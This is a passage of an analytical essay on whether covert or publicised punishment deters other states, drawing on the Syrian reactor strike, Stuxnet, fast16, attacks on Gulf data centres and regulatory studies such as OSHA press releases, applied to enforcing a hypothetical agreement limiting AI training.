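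President Bush explained the timing five days later at a news conference (White House, 2008). He wanted North Korea to realise that "we may know more about you than you think" and to give a full account of its nuclear activities. He wanted to show Iran and the rest of the world how destabilising proliferation would be in the Middle East, and to see the UN resolutions against Iranian enrichment enforced. He also hoped to increase pressure on Syria over Iraq, Lebanon and the Palestinians. Bush was using the raid to argue for sanctions and diplomacy, not threatening to bomb the next reactor.

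*U.S. Briefings on Syrian Nuclear Facility Seen as Boost for Israel's Deterrence* (Buck, 2008) reported that Israeli officials were satisfied with the American briefings and thought they had strengthened Israel's deterrence. The briefings gave Israel a public justification for the raid from a powerful ally, without Israel having to admit to carrying it out. But the officials had an interest in believing this, and their belief is not evidence that anybody in Tehran felt deterred.

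North Korea was best placed to react, because its customer's reactor had been destroyed and it had nuclear plans of its own. The State Department reported seeing less contact between North Korea and Syria after the raid, though it could not be certain that all cooperation had stopped. The decline began before the disclosure, so publicity cannot have caused it. Fear may not have caused it either, since the two countries had less to cooperate on once the reactor was gone.

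North Korea had also assured the United States that it was not cooperating with any foreign country in violation of international law and would not do so in future. That assurance, too, followed private American complaints that had begun in September 2007, well before the public briefing. A week after the briefing, a reporter asked the White House spokesman, Tony Fratto, whether North Korea had responded, and he said he was "not aware of a specific response" (White House, *Press Briefing by Tony Fratto*, 2008).

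The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* gives another explanation for North Korea's silence, linking it to a tentative agreement under which the country would not deny the American account of its proliferation. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, did respond, telling a Qatari newspaper that the building had been "a military site under construction".

The disclosure may also have taught would-be violators that a secret programme can come close to success. Bush himself concluded that such programmes can exist without anyone knowing about them. Syria had worked on its reactor for about six years before the United States had conclusive evidence, and by then Syria was within months of being able to run the reactor. An optimistic violator could conclude that a slightly faster or better-hidden project would have succeeded.

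### Israel's admission in 2018

By March 2018 few governments can have doubted that Israel had bombed the reactor. Bush had described his discussions with the Israeli prime minister in his 2010 memoir. Israel nevertheless released cockpit film, photographs and intelligence reports, and several of its officials added a warning. The intelligence minister, Israel Katz, wrote that the operation showed Israel would never allow nuclear weapons to those who threatened its existence, "Syria then, and Iran today".

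AFP's *Israel defence minister says 2007 Syria strike message to enemies* (2018) quotes the minister, Avigdor Lieberman, as addressing "everyone in the Middle East" about the growth of Israel's military strength. SpaceWar reported that Gadi Eisenkot, the chief of staff, spoke of the strike's message and also referred to the 1981 raid on Iraq. Israel could now openly cite both raids as a consistent record going back almost forty years, which it could not do while it refused to admit to the 2007 strike.

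These officials evidently thought that an acknowledged strike would deter better than one that everybody attributed to Israel without an admission. They may have been right. In the onlooker model, an admission can settle the motive, which had been in more doubt than the attacker's identity, and it publicly commits the state to doing the same again. It adds almost nothing about who acted if the onlooker is already sure.

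Israel had other reasons to speak about the raid in 2018. The World notes that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had spent months calling for tougher action against Iran, and that a memoir by Ehud Olmert, the prime minister at the time of the raid, was about to appear. The Israeli military also pointed out that Islamic State had captured the area around the reactor site after 2011, which is an argument for having destroyed the reactor whether or not anyone ever found out who did it.

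The admission's effect on Iran is also impossible to isolate. About seven weeks later, the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement under which Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Any change in Iranian policy during 2018 could easily have been a response to the withdrawal.

### Stuxnet before and after its discovery

While it kept quiet about the Syrian raid, the Bush administration was also hiding an operation of its own. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that Bush authorised Stuxnet after seeing the results of a test in 2006, and that an agent secretly installed it in Iran in the autumn of 2007. When Bush told reporters in April 2008 that the Syrian case, which he had just made public, should send a message to Iran, the United States and Israel were probably already sabotaging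 Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. That sabotage was a far more direct response to Iran's own conduct than the bombing of the Syrian reactor, but it could not serve as a warning because it was still secret.

Stuxnet stayed hidden for three years. Rovner and colleagues point out that Iran's total production of enriched uranium rose during that time. It might have risen faster without the sabotage, but other states could not see any lost production. They saw Iran defy UN resolutions and still increase its output, which in the onlooker model would sharply lower their belief in enforcement.

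The onlookers did know that Iran faced sanctions, so they would not have thought it had escaped punishment altogether. But the sanctions were public, and whatever deterrence they provided did not come from Stuxnet.

Stuxnet was discovered in 2010 because it spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash, not because its creators chose to reveal it. Press reports in 2012 named the United States and Israel as its creators. From then on, a government with nuclear ambitions could know that sabotage had reached a heavily protected plant, who had probably done it and why, and that the plant had kept running.

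Zero Day reports that the discovery of Stuxnet led Iranian engineers to suspect sabotage whenever equipment misbehaved. Stuxnet could therefore keep delaying Iran's nuclear programme after it had stopped doing damage. Engineers elsewhere may have begun to worry too, but neither Zero Day nor Rovner and colleagues mention another government that changed its nuclear plans because of Stuxnet.

The operation was probably not designed with other governments in mind. Zero Day describes its aim as slowing the enrichment programme to buy time for negotiations with Iran. Rovner and colleagues attribute the agreement reached in 2015 to sanctions and diplomatic incentives. They think sabotage was at most a contributing factor, if Iranian leaders had come to fear that cheating would fail. By 2021, eleven years after the operation became public, Iran had still not given up enrichment at Natanz, and Israel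 was sabotaging the site again.

### Fast16 and twenty years of secrecy

In April 2026 the security firm SentinelOne published the first analysis of fast16, a piece of code whose oldest parts date from about 2005. Symantec's *Fast16* then confirmed that the code interfered with computer simulations of nuclear explosions, almost certainly to sabotage weapons research. Zero Day cites evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally wrote it.

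The target was most likely Iran. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that the timing and the focus on uranium pointed to Iran, although he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. All three were doing secret nuclear work in 2005. If only one of them was the target, the other two were onlookers that an enforcer would want to deter, but they could have learned nothing from the sabotage. Syria went on building its reactor, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

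Even the victims may never have recognised the sabotage. Symantec does not know how they responded to the false results, but it found signs that they had gone back to an older version of their software, perhaps because they blamed the newer one. Albright adds that Iran's weapons programme had design problems and gaps in its scientific knowledge before 2003, and that these probably persisted. The victims could reasonably have attributed poor simulation results to faulty software or to these existing problems, without suspecting a foreign government.

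Albright thought fast16 could have badly disrupted its target by wasting time and money and lowering morale. It may therefore have succeeded in delaying the target, but it did nothing to deter other states for about two decades.

The exposure of fast16 might have some deterrent effect now. Zero Day calls it a reminder to Iranian officials and engineers that no part of their programme is safe from sabotage, and other governments can read the same reports. But nobody has admitted responsibility for fast16, its victim is still uncertain, and the software it attacked is long out of date.

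The case weakens the earlier assumption that half of all secret operations come to light within a few years. Fast16 stayed hidden from the public for about 21 years, and it might have stayed hidden longer if thieves had not leaked a set of American intelligence tools in 2017, one of which contained its name. A government that took this seriously would be slower to conclude that violators go unpunished just because no sabotage had been reported. It would also have a new reason to suspect sabotage whenever one of its own projects failed, including projects that broke no rule.

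### Open strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and publicly acknowledged it. They had already spent about twenty years trying to slow the programme by other means, including operations that stayed secret. Covert sabotage had delayed the programme, but they still had to choose between bombing it and accepting it.

In May 2026 Zero Day published satellite images of recent bomb damage at Parchin, a military complex linked to Iran's earlier weapons work. It reported that the attacks had not completely eliminated the nuclear programme, and that the United States and Israel were still pressing Iran to end it or pause it for many years. By then Iran had suffered both secret and open attacks without giving in. Making a punishment public does not make the punished state comply, though it may help the punishment influence other states.

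It is too early to say how other governments have reacted. A state that started a secret programme after June 2025 might escape notice for years, as Syria did, and one that abandoned its plans might never be found out. Governments could draw opposite lessons from the strikes. One might decide that a nuclear programme is not worth the risk of being bombed. Another might notice that Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, was attacked while North Korea, which has several, was not, and decide to work faster and hide better.

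A forbidden AI project raises the same problem. If the members expect an enforcer to attack unfinished projects but hold back once a violator has a very powerful system, they will learn from each public strike that violating the agreement is dangerous, but that the danger ends once the project succeeds.

### North Korea's missile tests

American press reports in 2017 described a secret US effort to make North Korean missile tests fail. The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others because it comes only from press reports. But other governments can watch a missile launch from a distance, so they could see many of the failures themselves, which they could not do at Natanz.

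Other states could not see the cause of the failures, and new missiles often fail without sabotage. Suppose that half of the tests of a new type would fail without it, and that the onlooker's other values are as before, including its belief that an enforcing regime ruins eight projects in ten. One failed test then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, below the 2.33 needed to deter. Two failures would be enough, but after a single success it would take five failures.

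North Korea first successfully tested intercontinental missiles in 2017, the same year that reports of US sabotage of its missile programme appeared. Other governments therefore heard about the sabotage at about the time they learned that it had not stopped the programme. If the reports were accurate, they may have persuaded some states that the United States was willing to interfere, but the launches would have made them doubt that it could do so effectively.

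### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran itself has since attacked computing sites. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. About a month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets in the Gulf. It then threatened Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, but did not attack it.

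These attacks did not enforce an agreement. Neither Amazon nor the countries hosting its data centres had broken a limit on AI, and a government could not have protected its data centres by training smaller models. It might have protected them by staying out of the conflict, refusing American companies, or building farther from Iran. Other states therefore do not learn what happens to violators of an agreement just because an attack is carried out openly.

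Other governments did learn something about how vulnerable such sites are. Large data centres use enormous amounts of power at fixed, publicly known addresses, and Help Net Security notes that cheap drones can reach these costly buildings. If the Gulf attacks persuaded the onlooker in the earlier MAIM example that an attack on its project would succeed nine times in ten instead of five, its overall risk would rise from 27 to about 49 per cent, still well short of the 83 per cent needed to deter it.

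The outages also gave customers direct evidence of the damage, but a secret training run has no customers to notice when it stops. If an enforcer bombed the building, other states would see that it had done so, but the quieter methods Help Net Security describes, such as interfering with cooling and power controls, would leave less evidence of who had acted and perhaps nothing for other states to see.

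Wartime attacks on data centres could make later enforcement harder to recognise, even when the enforcer announces it. The earlier likelihood ratio of 4 for an announced attack assumed that rivalry alone would produce such an attack in two cases out of ten. If attacks on data centres become a normal part of war and the onlooker raises that estimate to four in ten, the ratio falls to 2. For an onlooker with no rival likely to attack it, *mq* then reaches only about 0.37, so the onlooker breaks the agreement even though it saw an enforcer openly destroy a forbidden project.

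## Statistical studies of whether states learn from the treatment of others

Statistics on many states may reveal deterrence that the history of a single state does not. If punishing some states deters others, fewer states should start forbidden programmes once punishment becomes likely, and the drop should be greatest among those with the most to lose. Political scientists have looked for such patterns in nuclear programmes, separatist movements and military disputes.

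### Nuclear programmes that never began

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. In the 1970s the US Congress began passing laws that required penalties for states seeking nuclear weapons, and the United States began to impose them regularly. Miller found that the sanctions seldom stopped a programme already under way, but they seem to have deterred states that depended heavily on the United States from starting one.

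A selection effect can explain both results. Governments consider the likely penalty before they start, so the most vulnerable ones never do, and those that go ahead have mostly decided that they can bear it. Suppose that 20 governments want a nuclear weapon. Twelve depend on American trade and would give up the weapon to keep it, while the other eight trade little with the United States. If everyone knows about the sanctions in advance, only the eight start. The United States imposes sanctions on all eight, and one gives in. A count of sanctions cases would show one success in eight, although the policy had worked on 13 of the 20 governments.

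Now suppose that the United States has the same policy but reveals it to each government only after that government has started a programme. All 20 start, and 13 give in when sanctions are imposed. The success rate rises from 12.5 to 65 per cent, but 12 more programmes have begun, and some may get close to a weapon before anyone notices. An enforcer that judged secret sabotage by how often it stopped its targets could be misled in the same way, because it would have so many successes only if no government had been deterred from starting.

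Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, found that sanctions ended an existing nuclear programme in only 3 of 22 cases, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Miller expects sanctions to work at that stage mainly when they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had started their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws.

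The "secret" in Miller's title therefore refers to the unseen success of sanctions. The laws and sanctions were public, and they could deter only governments that knew about them. His results support announcing penalties and imposing them openly, but do not show that a hidden punishment can deter anyone. They also cannot show whether an announced threat would be enough by itself, as MAIM's defenders might hope, because the United States began imposing sanctions regularly at about the time it passed the laws.

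Fuhrmann suggested that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 might partly reflect the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, made a similar point about the main nuclear exporters, which began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s. Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws were not. He added that export controls would not explain why no state firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s, while several other states have.

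This answers the question about timing well but doesn't show what the deterred governments were thinking. Macdonald pointed out that the book has less evidence from inside those governments, and Miller agreed in the roundtable that he had mostly judged the threat by how states behaved. But a state may believe a threat and go ahead anyway because it hopes to keep its programme hidden, or it may hold back for reasons unrelated to sanctions.

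Onlookers can also learn from what happens to states that comply. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), also by Miller, argues that the threat of sanctions works only if a government believes it can avoid them by showing restraint. Libya gave up its unconventional weapons programmes in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. Covert sabotage makes such assurances harder to believe. If a permitted training run fails, the compliant state has little reason to trust the enforcer's denial of sabotage, because the enforcer also denies the sabotage it does carry out.

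### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied a harsher punishment than sanctions. Using data from 1941 to 2000, they examined when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons. They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged.

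Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for past violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Fox and colleagues reran their data and code in 2020 and got the same figures. This confirms the calculation, but there are still few cases to study. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts only a little over a dozen occasions since 1941 on which nuclear facilities have been targeted.

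The study explains attackers' choices. It doesn't measure whether other states gave up their own programmes after an attack, so it isn't evidence for or against general deterrence. Its findings do support the idea that a violator with no old enemies has little to fear, which other states could already have suspected after the raid on Syria's reactor.

A working paper by Fuhrmann and Kreps also reports that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. This would weaken the earlier argument that secrecy makes governments readier to punish violators. But the data include strikes that governments only considered. Wherever the analysis counts these together with actual strikes, it treats a government that dropped a planned raid for fear of retaliation the same as one that went ahead.

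### Concessions to separatists

A government with several restless minorities is in much the same position as the chain store facing one competitor after another. *Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) used data on all separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement when the country had many ethnic groups and when the land that others might later claim was valuable. Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* adds laboratory experiments with undergraduates and studies of Indonesia and the Philippines. She interprets Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh as warnings to the country's other minorities that they would suffer if they tried to secede.

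These findings concern what governments do in front of an audience, not whether the audience learns from it. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, writing for War on the Rocks, an American website on security policy, report research showing that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges than those that hold firm. One would expect this pattern if other groups were watching, but also if governments tended to make concessions when they were already weak, since a weak government attracts challengers whatever it does.

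Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, tested the theory again with a new data set and found no support for it. According to their research group, PIC Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, the data set includes 479 conflicts, and most of the movements were non-violent. In a supplement to the article, Sambanis and colleagues discuss incomplete coverage, a serious problem in this kind of research. A list compiled from well-known conflicts can easily miss a group that never took up arms, perhaps because it had seen what happened to another group. Miller also had to look for such unseen successes of deterrence.

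PIC Lab describes the new test as a test of whether governments refuse concessions because they expect later challengers. A negative result doesn't show that later challengers ignore how earlier ones were treated. Bormann and Savun accept that several recent studies have cast doubt on Walter's argument, and try to specify the conditions under which it still holds. Because the evidence is divided, separatist conflicts give only weak support to the idea that punishing one group deters the rest, even when the punishment is a war that everyone can see.

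### Backing down in military disputes

The closest estimate of what uninvolved states learn comes from Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They used a standard data set of 2,332 militarised incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to actual fighting. For each year, they checked whether one state in a pair had started a dispute with the other. A state that yielded in a dispute without using force received a bad-reputation score of 1 the following year, which then fell by 0.1 each year until it reached zero.

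Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that states that had yielded the year before were more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as states that had not yielded in ten years. This estimate controls for military and economic strength, distance, alliances, type of government and the number of recent disputes. When they left out challenges from the state that had won the concession, the increase fell from over 100 per cent to about 60 per cent, which suggests that other states had also noticed but reacted less strongly.

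The effect of yielding depended on the subject of the dispute. A state that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, whereas yielding over something else had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. An enforcer's strictness about nuclear weapons may therefore do little to deter states considering a forbidden training run. Winning a dispute by force also seemed to deter challenges. States that had not done so in the past ten years were 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than those that had done so the year before.

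A secret punishment can look to others like backing down. Suppose ten capable states each have a 5 per cent chance of starting a forbidden project in a given year, and an apparent failure to punish a violator raises this by 60 per cent, to 8 per cent. If the effect fades evenly over ten years, the ten states would start, on average, between one and two extra projects because of one operation they never heard about. This is only a rough illustration, since a government that says nothing about a breach may only seem slow, whereas yielding to a military threat is a public defeat.

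In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had not measured reputation. They define it as what other states believe about a state's willingness to risk war, but they measured whether the state yielded or won. A state that keeps winning may just be good at winning disputes. She also doubted that all governments draw the same conclusion from a dispute, since the parties themselves often disagree about who won.

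Controlling for national strength partly answers this objection, though such controls are crude. The rest of the objection is especially damaging where secrecy is involved, because outcomes can reasonably substitute for beliefs only when everyone can see the outcomes.

### Whether past conduct matters at all

Other political scientists doubt that governments pay much attention to how a state behaved in earlier disputes. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations in the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers used an opponent's record of backing down to predict what it would do. In his view, leaders look at the opponent's power and its stake in the present case.

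If Press is right, onlookers also learn less from open punishment than the earlier model assumed. In that model, an onlooker that saw one violator punished became certain that it faced an enforcing regime. Suppose instead that the onlooker sees only some chance that the earlier case is a guide to its own, and otherwise keeps its starting belief. Deterrence still requires an expected chance of punishment, *mq*, above 0.40. With the original values, including a starting *m* of 0.3, *mq* changes as follows:

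| Chance that the earlier case is a guide | *mq* after open punishment | *mq* after a known violation with no visible response |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 0% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Open punishment deters this onlooker only if it thinks there is at least a 29 per cent chance that the earlier case is relevant. If it thinks the chance is lower, it will break the agreement whether or not the enforcer publicises its action. The enforcer then loses little deterrence by acting secretly, so it might as well choose the method that best combines a long delay to the project with a low risk of war.

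Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), made a narrower argument based on psychology. He argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to its circumstances, so adversaries do not acquire reputations for weakness. But leaders attribute unwelcome firmness to the adversary's character and expect more of it. If so, a government that wants to break an agreement would learn from open punishment of another violator that the enforcer is firm, while silence would do little harm to the enforcer's reputation. The reverse may be true of members that want the agreement enforced, who would attribute a welcome punishment to special circumstances and an unwelcome silence to the enforcer's character.

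Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think that critics who doubt reputation matters have looked for its effects at the wrong time. Once a crisis begins, leaders concentrate on new information, such as troop movements. By then, the opponent's earlier conduct has already shaped their view of what it cares about. One of their examples is Argentina, which invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982. Its foreign minister had concluded from Suez in 1956, and more recently from Rhodesia, that Britain would negotiate rather than fight. Argentina was not involved in either episode, and it drew this conclusion before the crisis began. The conclusion was wrong, since Britain sent a task force.

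Past conduct may matter more for sabotage than for the conventional threats in these studies, because a state can't display its ability to sabotage as it can its missiles. Even the leaders Press describes, who care only about power and interests, would learn something about the state's power from a successful operation if they heard of it.

Evidence that a state carries out its threats may not be enough to make others comply. Pfundstein Chamberlain found that between 1945 and 2007 the United States always followed through when it threatened force to make another state change course in a crisis. Yet after the Cold War, most of these threats failed. Saddam Hussein expected an American attack in 2003 but resisted because he doubted that the United States would accept the costs of overthrowing him. In the model, his *mq* would have been close to 1, but he expected *L*, the loss from punishment,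 to be bearable. The selection effect may exaggerate this failure rate, since a state that gives way early never receives an explicit threat. Pfundstein Chamberlain also accepts that nobody would take American demands very seriously if the United States never followed through.

Punishing a violator can weaken later threats. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, argues that fighting can leave a country war-weary, and that foreign governments notice and expect less resolve from it afterwards. Its evidence includes survey experiments with the public and with members of the UK Parliament. If an open strike on a datacentre led to a long conflict, onlookers might decide that the enforcer would not strike again. Covert sabotage is less likely to make the enforcer's public war-weary.

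### What these data can show about secrecy

None of these studies compares secret punishment with open punishment.

| Study | Period | Events in the data | Measures what other states or groups did later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 1950–2000 | American nuclear sanctions | Yes, whether states started weapons programmes |
| Fuhrmann and Kreps | 1941–2000 | Attacks on nuclear facilities, carried out or considered | No |
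| Walter | 1956–2002 | Governments' responses to separatists | Yes, but other work disputes the theory |
| Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo | 1816–2001 | States that yielded or won in disputes | Yes, whether they started new disputes |

All four data sets end before fast16 and Stuxnet, so they omit the best-known cases of cyber sabotage. Newer data would not automatically solve the problem, because an operation that is still secret appears in the data as no punishment.

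Researchers could learn more from operations that later became public. They could compare how other governments behaved while an operation was hidden with how they behaved after its exposure, as historians can do for a single case such as Stuxnet. Even a large collection of such cases would make sabotage look less effective than it is, because operations that fail or spread out of control are probably more likely to be exposed than those that work.

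The closest evidence on secrecy versus openness concerns violations rather than punishments. In 1963 American intelligence analysts thought that a Chinese nuclear test probably would not lead India to start a weapons programme. After China tested a bomb in 1964, they put the chance that India would start one at better than even. These were only forecasts, and the analysts had probably also noticed the debate that the test set off in India. Miller argues in the roundtable that a weapon acquired in secret, like Israel's, is less likely to make other states follow, because it leaves them unsure what the new nuclear state can do and keeps the subject out of politics. If governments do react more strongly to an open violation than to a suspected one, the same may be true of punishments, but nobody appears to have tested this on states.

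## Field studies and experiments on publicised and private punishment

Regulators punish companies far more often than governments punish one another, and they publicise only some of the penalties. Researchers can therefore compare how other companies behave after a publicised penalty with how they behave after a similar one that few people heard about. These comparisons come closer than any of the studies of states to showing whether publicity itself deters.

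### Press releases about workplace safety

The most useful example comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace-safety law in much of the United States. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The agency's director called this "regulation by shaming". OSHA sent the releases, which described the violations and penalties, to local newspapers and trade publications.

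In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) treated the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the first. Johnson examined inspections of other workplaces in the same sector and area over the next three years, comparing those near a site just above the cutoff with those near a site just below it.

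OSHA publicised the cases but did not announce the rule, so employers could learn of the rule only by seeing a press release or talking to someone who had. Any effect on other employers therefore came from the examples. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, in which states declare the threat but may hide the sabotage.

Regional offices followed the rule loosely. According to the article's online appendix, about 7 per cent of penalties below the cutoff led to a press release, and crossing the cutoff raised that by 24 percentage points. Inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per visit at workplaces within five kilometres of a site above the cutoff. To estimate the effect of an actual release, Johnson in effect divided 0.40 by 0.24, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73 per cent from the average of 2.3 without a release.

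That division is valid only if crossing the cutoff affected the neighbours solely through press releases. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) tested several other penalty levels as if each were the cutoff and found no effect at any of them. He also found that, before 2009, penalties just above $40,000 improved neighbours' compliance in the two regions that already had the rule, but not elsewhere.

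The 73 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about a fifth to the disappearance of every violation. Johnson also had data on violations only where OSHA inspected. If publicity made the most dangerous workplaces safer, they would have fewer accidents and so fewer inspections, and the remaining sample would overstate the improvement. He therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties fell by about as much as before, though this result is less certain (p = 0.07).

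The 2017 draft also found 47 per cent fewer inspections prompted by serious accidents around sites above the cutoff. This estimate is too large to take literally. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only about a quarter, so each release would have had to prevent more accidents than normally happened. A reduction is believable, but its estimated size is probably due in part to chance.

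The releases told employers about violations as well as penalties, and compliance improved. By contrast, in the die-throwing experiment, which had no penalties, news of other people's lies led more people to lie.

### Why the publicity worked

Johnson considered two explanations. Managers may have concluded from the news that OSHA was more likely to inspect and fine them, or they may have feared similar publicity about themselves because workers and others would punish them for it. Under the first explanation, managers learned about a punishment, which is what general deterrence requires, while under the second the publicity was itself a punishment.

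He favours the second explanation, mainly because the effect of the releases varied with union strength. In areas with strong unions, a release led to 1.77 fewer violations at similar workplaces within ten kilometres, a fall of about 75 per cent, but it had no detectable effect where unions were weak. He found the same pattern when he compared states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay union dues.

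OSHA applied the same rules in both kinds of area, so managers in weakly unionised areas could learn as much about OSHA from a release as managers elsewhere. They did not visibly improve, and they had little reason to, because OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1 per cent of workplaces in 2016 and the average inspection in Johnson's data led to penalties of about $4,600. In the onlooker model, a release could raise *m*, the belief that the regulator punishes violators, but *q* and *L* were so small that the expected punishment stayed negligible.

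The penalised employers themselves provide some further support. They had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections if their penalty was above the cutoff for a press release, compared with an average of about 2.5. They had just paid an OSHA penalty, so they could hardly have learned from a press release that OSHA imposes penalties. But this sample was small, and the result was no longer statistically significant when inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents were excluded.

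Johnson also checked which violations the neighbours corrected. If they were reading the releases to learn OSHA's priorities, they should have corrected mainly the violations that OSHA had penalised at the publicised site. In the published figures, those violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection. Johnson took an earlier version of this result as evidence against learning about priorities. However, the penalised violations were initially less common, so they fell by about 25 per cent and the others by only 15 per cent, which means managers may have learned something about enforcement.

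Small newspapers were more likely than large ones to report on a press release. Where the main local paper served few postcodes, a release led to 1.29 fewer violations at similar workplaces between 5 and 50 kilometres away, compared with 0.42 fewer where the paper served many. Places with small newspapers surely differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if penalties affected other employers only when those employers heard about them.

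The 2017 draft found no improvement at workplaces in other sectors, even nearby ones. Their managers could read the same newspapers, but they evidently did not think a case in another industry concerned them. States may react the same way when an enforcer openly punishes a state unlike them. A wealthy democracy with large commercial datacentres might learn little from the punishment of a sanctioned state that trained its model on smuggled chips.

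### One press release and 210 inspections

Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Figures in his appendix come close to reproducing this. They require a benchmark for the effect of one inspection, and the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study, gives one from earlier research: a typical inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 per cent. If a release reduces violations by a fraction *f* across a group of workplaces that OSHA later inspects *N* times, it is worth roughly

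*N* × *f* / 0.48 inspections.

| Similar workplaces counted | Fall in violations, *f* | Later inspections per group, *N* | Equivalent inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 73% | 20 | 31 |
| Within 10 km | 37% | 54 | 41 |
| Within 25 km | 37% | 167 | 128 |
| Within 50 km | 30% | 340 | 213 |

The result depends mostly on how far the news is assumed to travel. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within five kilometres, which gave a result of "at least 40". It also gave a range of 28 to 48 per cent for the effect of one inspection, and using the lower end would raise the result for 50 kilometres from 213 to about 365.

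The comparison also favours press releases because it counts a release's effect on hundreds of other workplaces but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. If news of inspections spreads by word of mouth, inspections deter other employers too. And OSHA cannot issue a release without first inspecting a site and penalising it, so publicity cannot replace inspections.

Publicity can add a great deal to a punishment's deterrent effect. An enforcer that ruins a training run without announcing it bears the expense of the operation but gives up that added deterrence. However, a press release costs OSHA almost nothing, while a saboteur that announces its work could lose access to the violator's computers and face retaliation.

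### Fines at paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied how a fine on one company affects others under the same regulator. It covers 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their own water pollution every month, so regulators learned of violations even without an inspection. Over the whole period, regulators imposed only 24 fines for these violations, averaging $48,000.

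Shimshack and Ward found that the probability of a violation fell by about 64 per cent across all the mills in the state in the year after a fine, and was still about 27 per cent lower in the second year. They found no statistically significant further effect on the fined mill itself. Including that uncertain effect raised the first-year reduction only to about 67 per cent.

Each regulator in the sample oversaw nine mills on average. If all nine responded about equally to a fine on one of them, the fined mill accounted for only about a ninth of the improvement. If a regulator could fine a mill in secret, it would keep the improvement at that mill but lose most of the improvement at the other eight.

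This extrapolates from a study in which publicity did not vary. Shimshack and Ward compared periods with and without recent fines, and did not ask mill managers what they had heard. They inferred that managers learned from fines on neighbouring mills because mills that had not been fined changed their behaviour. The data are also thin, since only eight of the 23 regulators imposed any fines. A regulator that starts issuing fines may become stricter in other ways at the same time. Shimshack and Ward allowed for inspections, national trends and lasting differences between states, but they could not rule out every such change.

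The mills responded to their regulator's behaviour, but the employers in Johnson's weakly unionised areas did not. A likely reason is that the mills already expected regulators to detect their violations. They reported their own emissions and were inspected about once a year, while most OSHA employers could expect no inspection. The mills were unsure whether the regulator would act on a violation, because it imposed about one fine for every 18 violations it recorded. A single fine gave them some evidence that it would.

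News of a punishment should therefore matter most to a state that already expects the enforcer to notice its project and be able to stop it, but doubts that the enforcer will act. This may describe a state that plans to train in a vast datacentre visible from space. The news may matter less to a state that has found a way to train on scattered, unregistered chips, unless the published case shows that the enforcer can find such projects too.

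Shimshack and Ward also looked at 44 formal actions that carried no fine, such as notices of noncompliance and administrative orders. These had no detectable effect on either the mill concerned or its neighbours. Other mills may have heard less about them. Even so, if an enforcer publishes a finding against a violator but hides the sabotage, onlookers may see no penalty and ignore the finding.

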